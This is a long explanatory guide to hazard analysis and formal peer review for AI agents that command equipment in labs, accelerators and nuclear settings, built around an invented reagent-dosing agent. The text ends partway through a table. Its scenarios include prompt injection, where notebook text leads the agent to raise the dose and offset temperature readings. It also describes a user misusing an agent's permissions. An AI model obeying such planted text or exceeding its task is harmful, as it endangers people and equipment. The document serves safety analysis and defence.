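# Hazard analysis and formal peer review for AI agent tasks in safety-critical settings

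## Hazard analysis, peer review and AI agents: the background

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways in which work could cause harm. Engineers do it before the work starts, to decide which protections are needed. In formal peer review, qualified people who did not write the analysis examine it, record what they find wrong, and hold the work back until each finding is resolved. Both practices are used in safety-critical work, where an error can kill, injure, or seriously damage property or the environment. Chemical plants and nuclear sites have relied on them for decades. An AI agent is a system in which a language model (the kind of text-generating software behind chatbots) plans steps and carries them out through tools, such as software commands or laboratory instruments. Once an agent can open a valve or move a magnet, its tasks need the same analysis and review that safety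 engineers already apply to the tasks of people and machines.

### Loss, hazard, cause, risk and control

Hazard analysis distinguishes between losses, hazards and causes. In a warehouse where forklifts carry pallets along an aisle that people cross on foot, the *loss*, or the outcome to prevent, is a crushed pedestrian. The *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to that loss under some conditions, in this case a moving forklift with a person inside its stopping distance. The *causes* are whatever brings about that state, such as a rack that blocks the driver's view at a corner, or a lunch break that sends fifty people into the aisle just as a delivery arrives.

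This hazard can arise without any equipment failing. The brakes work, the driver keeps to the speed limit, the pedestrian uses the marked crossing, and the truck is still too close to stop. Equipment can also fail without creating a hazard, as when a truck's battery dies in its charging bay. The hazard is also distinct from the loss, because on most days the driver swerves or the pedestrian jumps back and nobody is hurt. An analyst who looks only for broken parts will therefore miss the blind corner, and counting injuries won't reveal it until someone gets hurt.

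The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the country's national laboratories, uses "hazard" more broadly. DOE's *Integration of Hazard Analyses* (2020), a handbook of good practice, defines a hazard as a "source of danger", meaning a material, energy source or operation that could do harm, however unlikely that is. By that definition, the forklift itself is a hazard even when parked. The narrower meaning, a dangerous state, suits the work of AI agents better because an instrument can detect that a truck is too close or a reactor too hot. Listing a forklift or a reagent as a hazard doesn't provide a threshold to enforce.

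*Risk* combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. A *hazard control* is a measure that removes the hazard, makes it less likely or limits the harm. The handbook ranks controls by how well engineers expect them to work. The best controls eliminate the hazard or substitute something less dangerous. For example, if the canteen is moved, nobody crosses the aisle. The next best option is to have less of the dangerous thing, such as fewer trucks at noon. Engineering controls such as a fence come third, followed by administrative controls such as driver training, and then protective equipment such as a bright vest. Controls lower on the list generally depend more on people remembering them.

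Some risk remains after controls are in place, because people can, for example, climb a fence. This is the *residual risk*, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. Sanford Lab's *Work Planning and Control Standard* (2026), which governs work at an underground research facility in South Dakota, includes that decision in its definition of risk assessment. The assessor considers whether the existing controls are adequate and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. DOE's order *Safety of Accelerators* (5 August 2026) requires the contractors who run DOE's particle accelerators to describe the risk both without controls and with them. If a task's risk is tolerable only because of one interlock (a device that blocks an action until conditions are safe), the comparison shows how large the risk would be with that interlock out of service.

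### The working cycle, and where review enters it

At the national laboratories, hazard analysis sits inside a cycle that DOE calls integrated safety management. DOE's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), last amended in 2018, sets out five functions for any work that could affect workers, the public or the environment:

1. Define the work. Managers turn a mission into tasks, set expectations and allocate resources.
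2. Analyse the hazards. Staff identify the hazards of the work and sort them into categories.
3. Control the hazards. Staff agree on the standards that apply, choose controls, put them in place, and establish the "safety envelope", the limits within which the work may proceed.
4. Work within the controls, after confirming that everything is ready.
5. Learn from the results. Staff gather evidence on whether the controls were adequate and improve the next round of planning.

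The cycle repeats for as long as the work lasts, and more dangerous work requires more rigour. Berkeley Lab, in California, tells staff in its accelerator division to keep looking for hazards throughout an experiment, because people, equipment and processes change. It also warns them that researchers may bypass a control that gets in the way of the experiment, and it expects anyone who is unsure to stop work and talk to the team.

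Some review happens at the start, as at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, where teams from several disciplines write or review the scope of the work. The main checkpoint comes between the third and fourth functions, after the planners have chosen their controls and before work begins. Berkeley Lab requires a review and management's approval at that point. For work with toxic gas, live electrical parts, high stored energy or unsealed radioactive material, it also requires the agreement of a subject matter expert.

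Formal peer review needs reviewers who are both competent and independent, but the laboratories' documents do not always require both. Sanford Lab defines a subject matter expert by experience, education, training or background, which are tests of competence alone. DOE's accelerator order requires independence in the "readiness review" that a contractor must complete before it first tests a beam or begins routine operation. The contractor must resolve the issues that this review marks for correction before start-up. However, a readiness review mostly checks whether the hardware, staff and procedures match the safety analysis, while peer review is meant to check whether the analysis missed a hazard.

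The rules for starting up accelerators changed in 2026. Under the earlier rule, which Berkeley Lab wrote into its own safety manual, DOE had to approve the first beam tests and the start of routine operation at machines above 10 million electronvolts. Under the August order, the contractor only has to inform DOE before each of these steps, though DOE still approves the safety envelope.

The order appeared alongside a larger batch of revisions, which DOE announced on 13 August 2026. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the batch covers about 58 directives and does not weaken DOE's commitment to integrated safety management. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, who count 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, doubt that the commitment is intact. In a letter of 20 November 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee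 (2026) published, they asked DOE's acting inspector general to investigate. They raised questions and complaints, including one about the loss of formal ways to settle disputes, but reported no findings.

A contract change at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, bears on reviewers. The laboratory still has the order on integrated safety management in its contract, but it removed Order 442.2 on 18 August. DNFSB (2026), the federal board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites, lists that order under the title "Differing Professional Opinions". A Fermilab engineer who has lost a technical argument about safety now seems to have one fewer formal way to pursue it.

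### Where the methods came from

The methods used for the second function of the cycle have three main origins. The US military set out Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part can fail and what follows, in a 1949 procedure, when unreliable equipment was the chief worry. In the 1960s, engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each step of a process. In the 2000s, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued from systems theory that accidents in software-heavy systems often happen while every part works as designed. That idea led to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to look for commands that would be unsafe in some context. Each method still needs the kind of description its inventors had available: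 a list of parts for FMEA, a process design with stated intentions for HAZOP, and a map of who or what commands what for STPA.

### What an AI agent changes

An agent differs from a chatbot in that its output triggers actions. The model receives a goal, writes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. An invented example shows how this affects a hazard analysis. In a robotic laboratory, an agent doses a reagent into a cooled reactor. The temperature must stay below 80 °C, because above that the reaction can release heat faster than the cooling removes it and burst the vessel. The hazard is a reactor above 80 °C, and the possible losses are a destroyed reactor and an injured technician.

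A conventional controller would run a recipe written by an engineer, which reviewers could check line by line. The agent chooses its own steps. Given the goal of adding 200 millilitres by noon, it may drip the reagent in steadily, add four large portions, or change the stirring speed first, and no step exists until the agent writes it. The same is true of real systems such as the Accelerator Assistant at Berkeley Lab, which runs experiments on a particle accelerator by turning a physicist's request into a plan and then into computer code. An analyst therefore has no list of steps to start from and must work instead from the commands that the tools would allow.

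The same request can also lead an agent to take different actions on different days. A language model usually generates text by sampling each fragment from a range of probable ones, and a small change in a sensor reading or in wording can also lead to a different plan. Twenty safe runs are decent evidence about the next run when the recipe is fixed and the conditions are the same, but they are weaker evidence for an agent, because its next plan may be one that nobody has seen.

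Text that the agent reads can change what it does. For example, an old notebook entry in the laboratory's files might recommend doubling the dosing rate when a run is late. The agent may treat this as an instruction, even though nobody with authority over the reactor gave it. Attackers can also insert such text, a technique called prompt injection. Drawings of the plant do not show that the notebook can affect the dosing pump, so an analyst who works from them will not think to check for this.

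Many agents depend on a model hosted by an outside company, which can retrain or replace it. After such a change, the laboratory is running a different component under the same name. The laboratory's control over these changes depends on where the model runs. The Accelerator Assistant can use computers inside the accelerator's control network, where the laboratory can keep one version in place, or it can send requests to external models through secure gateways.

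Human operators do all of this too. They improvise, vary from day to day, believe incorrect paperwork, and leave and are replaced. This is a reason to adapt the older methods before throwing them out. But laboratories have long managed people through training, qualification for particular tasks, supervision, and a handover when somebody leaves. DOE's policy makes competence matched to responsibility one of its guiding principles. A change of model is also easier to miss than a change of operator.

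### Where agents work now

Agents already have access to the controls of particle accelerators. Berkeley Lab runs the Accelerator Assistant at its Advanced Light Source, a ring that circulates electrons to produce X-rays. The lab calls the agent the first system of its kind to conduct multi-stage physics experiments autonomously at a working facility. Thorsten Hellert and colleagues published the work in *Physical Review Research* in 2026. In one experiment, the agent measured how the height of the electron beam responds as the gap in a magnetic device opens and closes. It looked up the historical range of the gap, wrote the script, moved the gap through 30 points in both directions, and took five measurements at each point. The lab says preparing such work now takes about a hundredth of the time it used to.

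Osprey, the underlying software, lets staff review a plan before it reaches the hardware. In this run-time approval, a person consents to one particular plan, such as a 30-point sweep. A peer reviewer instead asks whether the hazard analysis has found the ways in which sweeps in general can go wrong.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design* reports that eight facilities installed Osprey in a first phase. The main benefit it reports there is faster access to machine parameters, so agents may not be moving equipment at all eight sites. Both laboratories report gains in speed, but neither gives the number of unsafe or mistaken commands, which a hazard analyst would want.

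Robotic laboratories are at an earlier stage, and their publicity somewhat overstates what they currently do. *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (10 March 2026), an article from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, describes a robot that carries samples to a microscope and an AI platform, SciLink, that can propose and plan experiments and analyse the data. The laboratory that would combine the two, for separating valuable minerals from waste, was still being assembled. In biology, too, the team was still "working toward" a system in which AI picks the next experiment and robots perform it. The invented dosing agent therefore goes slightly beyond what the article describes.

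Nuclear power plants have taken up AI quickly, but mainly for documents. In November 2024 Atomic Canyon announced a generative AI installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, reportedly the first on site at a US nuclear plant (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). On 18 August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) and several industry bodies opened a Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant to the North American fleet. One of its two tools answers questions using industry documents, and the other finds reports of relevant past events at other plants. By early October, AI had been offered for use in operations during the year at nearly all of the 94 US reactors and accepted at most of them, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report summarised in Chinese in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*.

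These assistants search and summarise documents but do not operate the plant. In the same report, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, rules out AI decisions about plant operation in both the short and the long term because of the regulation and risk involved. AI's influence on operation may still become slightly more direct, as Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a third tool later in 2026 that will guide staff through troubleshooting. A technician who follows wrong guidance can do as much harm as a wrong command.

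People have also begun using AI to prepare safety documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a test in which a DOE team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. FedScoop reports the time saved but not the number of errors. Nicholas Buggs, chief enterprise architect at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's information office, told a symposium that when his agency uses AI, subject matter experts are there "the whole time", checking its output.

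## Defining the task and deciding how much analysis it needs

A hazard analysis covers a task in its setting, not a model alone. The setting includes the tools the agent can use, the equipment those tools reach and the people nearby. The same language model could move magnets at an accelerator and search documents for a nuclear plant, but one wrong number would have very different consequences in the two jobs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard method exists for approving a "generic" vehicle. A developer's tests may measure how often a model misreads a number, but they can't determine whether that error would burst a reactor.

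The setting also includes the software between the model and the equipment. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, a program called BAIT MCP lets agents read instruments and move them. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* that BAIT MCP moves the hardware as soon as an agent calls it. Its developers left human approval to the "harness", the program that runs the agent. With the same model, tool and motor, the task is supervised if the harness requires the operator's approval first and unsupervised if it doesn't.

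### What a task description contains

An analyst first describes the task in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with it could check the description against the equipment. The table gives such a description for the dosing agent in the robotic laboratory. The example and all its figures are invented.

| Item | Dosing agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Add 200 mL of reagent in each run and finish the day's runs, with the reactor below 80 °C throughout |
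| Tools | Read the temperature, set the pump, start the next run |
| Permissions | Pump rate from 0 to 10 mL/min, with no cap on the total volume; no access to the cooling or the stirrer |
| Information read | One temperature sensor, the run schedule, the laboratory's notebook files |
| Equipment and people affected | Reactor, pump and cooling system; technicians who come in to collect samples |
| Operating limits | Approved reagent at its approved concentration; cooling and stirring on; reactor between 55 and 70 °C; operator reachable |
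| Reversibility | The agent can stop the pump, but nobody can take reagent back out of the reactor |
| Time available to intervene | 10 minutes: if the cooling fails, the reactor warms from its usual 60 °C by 2 °C a minute |
| Who is responsible | The laboratory manager accepts or refuses the residual risk; an operator on call, 15 minutes away, can stop the run |

Tools and permissions need separate rows because a tool often allows more than the task requires. The pump adds at most 10 millilitres a minute, so the agent needs at least 20 minutes to add the required 200 millilitres. But nothing limits the total, so an agent that left the pump on for an hour could add 600 millilitres. The agent has no access to the stirrer because the task doesn't require it, and this also gives the analyst fewer commands to examine.

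The information row has to include everything the agent can read, even what its designers don't expect it to use. It therefore lists the notebook files, which contain old dosing advice.

Reversibility is easy to overstate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act under risk, distinguishes the technical ability to restore the previous data from the practical ability to undo the consequences. For example, the agent can set the pump back to zero in a second, but the reagent already in the reactor will keep reacting and giving off heat.

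The analyst can see a problem in the last two rows before applying any formal method. The reactor can reach 80 °C in 10 minutes, but the operator needs 15 minutes to arrive. An on-call operator therefore does not protect against a cooling failure unless the operator can act remotely or something else stops the reaction.

### Operating limits

Operating limits are the conditions under which the agent may act. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", such as certain weather, places or times of day.

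The limits exist because nobody can show that the car drives itself safely everywhere. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, gives the examples of cameras that work poorly in low sun and brakes that need more distance on ice. The developer has to show that the car drives safely within the limits, detects when it has left them, and then reaches a safe state. The car can do this by handing control to the driver or by reaching a condition of minimum risk on its own.

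The dosing agent would fail the second requirement. It reads only a temperature sensor, so it can't detect that the cooling has stopped until the reactor starts to warm, and it has no way to detect that a technician has loaded a stronger reagent. Writing "approved concentration" into the limits achieves little unless a person or an instrument checks the bottle. The third requirement also needs care, because the operator is 15 minutes away and handing over control won't make the reactor safe in time. The laboratory needs a safe state that it can reach without a person, such as the pump off and the cooling on full, and a different one in case the cooling has failed. The upper limit of 70 °C helps because, at the expected rate of warming, it leaves five minutes before the reactor reaches 80 °C.

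Limits can include rules as well as physical conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could physically cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. Under the paper's scheme, leaving the limits voids every later safety guarantee, even if the robot can cope with the conditions. For road systems that use language models, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) proposes that the limits also name the model and tool versions, the conditions of human supervision, the fallback resources and the excluded cases. The dosing agent's limits should name the model version too.

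Research laboratories are a particular difficulty here because they exist to go beyond what people already know. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes a way round this for large facilities such as X-ray and neutron sources. The sample may behave unexpectedly, but the instrument has to stay within its normal range, and a person stays involved in experiments that probe unknown kinds of failure. This works when the sample and the danger are separate, but less well in a chemical reactor, where the unknown researchers want to study may be the amount of heat that could burst the vessel.

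### Agents that analyse and agents that command

Le Houx also distinguishes passive agents, which analyse or condense data, from active agents, which may steer a beam or control hardware. He considers the operational risk from passive agents minimal. An active agent can drive a motor into a collision, destroy a sample's surroundings or lose the beam in a way that damages the machine. He therefore wants a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its use, before an active agent manages a series of experiments on a valuable instrument. He would also make agents pass tests on a simulated instrument before they are allowed to command the real one. The paper doesn't report a trial of either proposal.

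The distinction is useful because a mistake in an analysis usually does no harm until someone acts on it. But an agent's purpose is a poor guide to whether it is passive. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) describes an agent that helps scientists analyse data at European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. The agent has the same permissions as the user who set it up, and a malicious user could make it flood the shared computing cluster with requests. According to the paper, its team still has to test how to stop users from unintentionally causing harm through an agent that acts on its own. An analyst should therefore call an agent passive only after checking what its account can do.

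Active agents also complicate the row on responsibility. Le Houx first argues that the facility is liable if an agent attempts something unsafe, because its hardware should have rejected the command. He then gives a formula that makes the user liable whenever the simulator had predicted the damage and the agent went ahead. These rules conflict when the simulator predicts a collision and the hardware fails to block it, so a laboratory should decide who is liable in that case before the work starts.

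### Screening: full analysis or a short check

Full analysis takes specialists' time, and some tasks, such as renaming image files, don't need it. Screening uses a short set of questions to determine how much analysis a task gets. Berkeley Lab does something similar with its list of hazards that require an expert's agreement. The published schemes for agents come mostly from office software and finance, so they need adapting for physical work.

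The simplest approach sorts individual actions into tiers. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) uses four: reading, small changes that the user can reverse, changes that affect outsiders or involve money or privacy, and destructive actions that are hard to reverse. The same tool can fall into different tiers depending on what the agent asks it to do. Setting the pump to 0, for example, would belong in a different tier from setting it to 10. The paper presents the tiers as research labels, not a security standard, and its examples involve emails, calendars and files.

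*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores the whole agent with a formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here I is impact, up to 10, A is autonomy, up to 5, and T is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. The maximum score is 38. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest. The paper's example is a read-only agent with 60 low-risk tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. It scores 9.2 and falls in the lowest tier, which seems right because adding more low-risk, read-only tools doesn't make an agent very dangerous.

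With the maximum impact of 10, the same agent scores 6 + 8 = 14, which is still in the lowest tier. An agent with an autonomy of 1 always stays in that tier, even if its mistakes could kill many people. An agent with an autonomy of 3 can score at most 26, so it can't reach the top tier. Low autonomy offsets severe consequences in this formula. That may be acceptable for ranking an office's software, but it makes the formula a bad screen, because someone has to guess the autonomy score before anyone has looked closely.

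*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a better rule for safety-critical work. It sorts agents by how many steps they take between human checkpoints, whether anyone can reverse their actions and how far a failure can reach. If a harm is irreversible and exceeds what the organisation will accept, as a burst reactor does, the organisation must prevent it regardless of the agent's other scores. It can do this by withholding a permission, for example, but it can't rely on detecting the harm or trying to undo it.

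A laboratory could adapt these ideas into a screen in which a single "yes" sends the task to full analysis and peer review:

- If the existing protections failed, could a command within the agent's permissions injure someone or do serious damage?
- Could such a command do lesser damage that nobody can undo, or that happens before anyone can stop it?
- Will people rely on the agent's output for a safety-critical decision without checking it independently?
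- Can the agent take on goals, tools or permissions that the task description doesn't list?

The dosing agent gets a "yes" on the first question. An agent that sorts microscope images for a student's report probably gets four "no" answers, so a short check is enough. In that check, a second competent person compares the description with the agent's actual permissions and records the result, because a "no" may be based on a mistaken belief that the agent lacks a permission. Estimates of how severe and how likely each harm is can wait for the full analysis.

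### An agent that drafts nuclear safety documents

Drafting agents have no actuators, so they are a test of whether "passive" really means low risk. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (March 2026) gives more detail on the department's one-day test of AI-written licensing text. Everstar's tool, Gordian, started from a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor and also listed missing information. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies the result as chapter 5 of an application, so it was well short of a complete one.

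An expert checked the pages for accuracy, omissions and consistency, and DOE reports that the pages showed "quality, rigor, and depth". Its announcement doesn't give the number of errors the expert found or compare it with the number in a human team's draft. DOE next plans a second agent to check AI-written documents against the regulator's guidance.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf had argued against such tools four months earlier, in AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). Their main objection is that the people responsible for a reactor come to understand and control its risks by writing these documents, and a team that receives finished pages may never do that thinking. They also expect language models to produce convincing text with subtle errors, which even experts will miss because people tend to trust automated output. Checking the text properly could take longer than writing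 it. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, goes further in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* and calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in this work.

Their evidence on accuracy is the weakest part of the case. They cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. Gordian is newer and worked from a document it was given. The objection about understanding also has less force here, because the test began with an existing safety analysis. It applies more strongly to another project DOE mentions, in which Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft used AI to generate the engineering and safety reports themselves. The objection about subtle errors still stands, because one expert's approval can't show how many errors the expert missed. DOE could find out by planting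 known errors in a draft and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Gordian counts as passive under Le Houx's definition, but a wrong dose limit in an application could lead to inadequate shielding years later. People would have plenty of time to intervene, but only if someone noticed the error. A drafting task therefore needs full analysis when the text sets a safety limit or argues that a protection is adequate, and much of that analysis will concern the checks between the draft and the finished plant. Correcting the format of a reference list needs only a short check.

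### A read-only adviser

Suppose the laboratory removes the dosing agent's access to the pump. The agent now displays "set pump to 8 mL/min", and the operator types in the number. The agent now counts as passive, and with an autonomy of 1 it would fall in the lowest tier of *Recursive Governance*. But if the operator enters every recommendation without checking it, the reactor receives the same doses as before.

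The operator is a protection only if they have the time, knowledge and independent information to reject a bad number. People also come to rely too much on advice that is usually right. An analyst should therefore treat the recommendation as a command unless the laboratory can show that operators check it. Du and colleagues describe AutoPILOT, a system of this kind under development at the Advanced Photon Source. It looks up instruments and drafts commands, and a user reviews each command before it runs. To test whether that review works, the facility could record how often users reject drafts and whether they reject the ones that are wrong.

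### An agent whose tasks take shape while it runs

A general-purpose agent is harder to describe, because nobody knows its tasks in advance. Similarly, in automated driving, ISO (2023) wrote its standard for describing operating limits mainly for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, and treats the limits of a car that can drive anywhere as "unlimited". If an agent's limits are unlimited, an analyst has nothing to check it against. Le Houx considers full autonomy an unacceptable risk at national facilities that many research groups share.

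Most working agents are less open-ended than that. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) lists "bounded tool access" as a main feature of the Accelerator Assistant. An analyst can define the task as the set of permitted commands and look for the most dangerous ways to issue them, in any order and with any permitted values.

Another approach is to screen each task as it arrives. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), written for business software, scores a task by the severity of the operation, the number of business objects it affects, whether it crosses organisational boundaries, and how often similar tasks failed in the past 30 days. The system moves a task to a stricter tier if the agent chooses a tool that changes data or if the task's scope grows. The agent doing the work can't lower its own tier. These triggers are sensible, but another agent does the scoring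 and can misjudge a request. A new kind of task also has no failure history, although it may be the one that most needs a human analyst.

Screening during the run can therefore refer a task to people, but it shouldn't approve a dangerous one. For example, if a researcher asks the dosing agent to rinse the reactor with solvent through the same pump, every command may fall within the agent's permissions. But the task description doesn't cover the solvent, its vapour or its effect on whatever remains in the vessel, so the laboratory should treat the rinse as a new task and screen it before anyone connects the solvent bottle.

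## Finding hazards by asking which commands would be unsafe

A full analysis begins with the commands in the task description. The dosing agent has two that act on equipment, "set pump rate" and "start next run". In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst identifies the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) teach the method in a handbook for practitioners. The analyst states the losses and hazards, then maps who commands what and the feedback they receive. The analyst then checks each command for four kinds of unsafe control action and looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. The results become constraints, which are rules about what the system must or must not do.

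The handbook's examples of accidents in which nothing broke include the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent. Its software was meant to shut the engines down as soon as sensors in the legs detected the landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers could have expected but nobody had written into the software's requirements. The software was already running when the legs unfolded because its developers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

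An analyst using STPA would have asked when shutting down the engines is dangerous. The easy answer is "before touchdown", which leads to the more useful question of what could make the software give the command too early. This line of questioning is easier to see after the crash.

### Losses and hazards

The dosing agent's task has two losses to prevent, an injured technician (L-1) and a destroyed reactor (L-2). The analyst then lists the hazards and links each one to its losses:

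- H-1: The reactor is above 80 °C (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: Reagent flows into the reactor while its sampling port is open (L-1).

H-2 comes from the row of the task description that mentions technicians collecting samples. A technician who opens the port during dosing could get splashed, even if the reactor is at a normal temperature.

Leveson and Thomas judge hazards by worst-case conditions, so a reactor at 81 °C counts as a hazard even if it might not burst on a given day. They exclude causes, such as a failed temperature sensor, from the list of hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it doesn't specify the condition that someone has to detect. If the list grows beyond about seven to ten hazards, they suggest combining some.

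The analyst reverses each hazard to get a first constraint, so H-1 becomes "the reactor must stay below 80 °C". A second constraint covers failure of the first. If the reactor passes 80 °C, something must detect it and limit the harm, for example by keeping people out of the room.

### Who commands what

The second step produces a map called a control structure. It shows each controller (a person or machine that gives commands), what it commands and what feedback it receives. The table gives the invented laboratory's map in words.

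| Controller | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory manager | Set the schedule and operating limits | Daily run reports |
| Operator on call | Stop the run | Messages from the agent |
| Dosing agent | Set pump rate, start next run | Reactor temperature |
| Technician | Load reagent, open the sampling port | Whatever is visible in the room |
| Cooling controller | Adjust the flow of coolant | Coolant temperature |

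The map already shows some problems. The agent receives no signal from the cooling system, the stirrer or the sampling port. The agent and the technician both act on the reactor, but neither can tell what the other is doing. The operator hears about trouble only from the agent, so if the agent is wrong about the temperature, the operator probably won't get a message.

Every controller also has a process model, STPA's term for the information the controller uses to choose its next command. For a person, this is a mental picture of the equipment. For the agent, it includes its instructions, the latest reading and any documents it has retrieved, so the notebook files belong on the map as an input to the agent. An arrow on the map means only that a command or information can travel that way. The receiver may not obey the command, and the information may be wrong.

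### Four kinds of unsafe control action

An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in some context. The table gives one example of each kind for "set pump rate".

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not set the pump to 0 when the reactor reaches 70 °C | H-1 |
| Given when dangerous | The agent sets the pump above 0 while the sampling port is open | H-2 |
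| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent starts the pump before the stirrer is running, so reagent collects in one place and reacts all at once when stirring begins | H-1 |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent leaves the pump on after 200 mL has gone in, so the reactor holds more reagent than its cooling can handle | H-1 |

Each entry lists the controller, the command, the kind of error, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because without it no one can tell whether "the agent sets the pump to 10" is safe. The context has to describe the real state of the equipment, such as a reactor at 70 °C. "When the agent has a wrong reading" doesn't belong there, because a wrong reading is a possible cause, and causes belong in the next step.

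An analyst can list several unsafe control actions of the same kind. Setting the pump above 0 while the cooling is off is another case where giving the command is dangerous. Because the command includes a number, the analyst should also check values that are too high and too low. "Start next run" needs the same four tests. For example, giving this command would be dangerous if nobody had emptied the reactor, because the second dose would be added to the first.

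Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as provably complete, but an analyst can still miss a context within one of them. Someone who didn't know that technicians take samples during runs would not write the second row. Existing protections don't remove rows from the table. If the laboratory had an alarm at 75 °C, the first row would stay, because the alarm might not work and the agent shouldn't depend on it.

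### Scenarios that explain the unsafe commands

A scenario explains why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why a correct command would have no effect. The two scenarios below explain the first row of the table, in which the agent does not stop the pump at 70 °C.

In this invented example, the cooling holds the reactor at 60 °C when the pump runs at 5 mL/min. At 10 mL/min, the reactor warms by 2 °C a minute. The designers allowed the higher rate because they expected the agent to watch the temperature and stop the pump in time. After the pump stops, the reagent already in the reactor can warm it by up to another 4 °C.

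The agent can act on a stale temperature reading because its temperature tool takes values from the laboratory's archive, which stores one reading every 15 minutes. Engineers built the archive for monthly reports, and it works well for those. At 12:00 it stores a reading of 60 °C. At 12:01 the agent, which is behind schedule, raises the pump rate from 5 to 10 mL/min. It then checks the temperature every minute and gets 60 °C each time. The reactor passes 70 °C at 12:06 and 80 °C at 12:11, but the archive doesn't store another reading until 12:15. The operator receives no message because the agent has found nothing to report.

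Every component in this scenario works as specified. The sensor is accurate, the archive stores its readings on time, the pump delivers the rate it receives, and the cooling runs at full power. The agent follows its rule to stop at 70 °C, using the reading it has. But somebody connected a tool made for monthly reports to a task that needs a fresh temperature every minute. Testing each component separately wouldn't reveal this problem, and a better sensor wouldn't fix it.

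**A misleading instruction in a document.** Suppose the laboratory has connected the tool directly to the sensor, so the readings are up to date. Two years ago, a chemist wrote in the notebook that runs behind schedule should go at full rate, and that users should subtract 10 °C from the temperature because the sensor read high. The advice was correct for that sensor, but the laboratory has since replaced the sensor and nobody has updated the notebook. The agent falls behind schedule, finds the entry, sets the pump to 10 mL/min and subtracts 10 °C from every reading. It stops the pump when it calculates 70 °C, but the reactor is already at 80 °C, and the remaining reagent can then raise the temperature to as much as 84 °C.

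In STPA's terms, the agent receives correct feedback but interprets it wrongly. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example from aircraft brakes. A wheel's speed can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the brake controller may interpret this as the aircraft having stopped. To cover security, they also ask whether an adversary could cause the same problem. Here an adversary could do so through prompt injection, so the protection should work regardless of who wrote the notebook entry.

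They also warn against listing causes one at a time, because causes can combine. The slow archive is harmless at 5 mL/min, since the reactor stays at 60 °C. The advice to use full rate is harmless if the agent has fresh readings and doesn't alter them, since the agent will stop in time. The two together take the reactor past 80 °C.

The other rows need scenarios too. The agent receives no signal from the sampling port or the stirrer, which explains the hazards in those rows. For the total volume, the agent might restart halfway through a run and begin counting from zero. The analyst also has to consider correct commands that fail to take effect. For example, the agent might set the pump to 0 after a technician has left it in manual mode, in which the pump does not respond to the agent.

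### Constraints precise enough to test

The analyst now rewrites each unsafe control action as a requirement that prevents it. The first row becomes "the agent must set the pump to 0 when the reactor reaches 70 °C", but nobody can test this until it includes a time limit.

Suppose a reading can be up to 1 minute old and the agent checks once a minute. The reactor can then warm for 2 minutes after it reaches 70 °C before the agent reacts, which takes it to 74 °C. If the pump needs up to 30 seconds to stop, the temperature can reach 75 °C, and the reagent already in the reactor can bring it to 79 °C. If readings can be up to 2 minutes old, the temperature can reach 81 °C. Readings must therefore be no more than 1 minute old, and the archive can't meet that limit.

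| Constraint | Test, with water in place of reagent |
|---|---|
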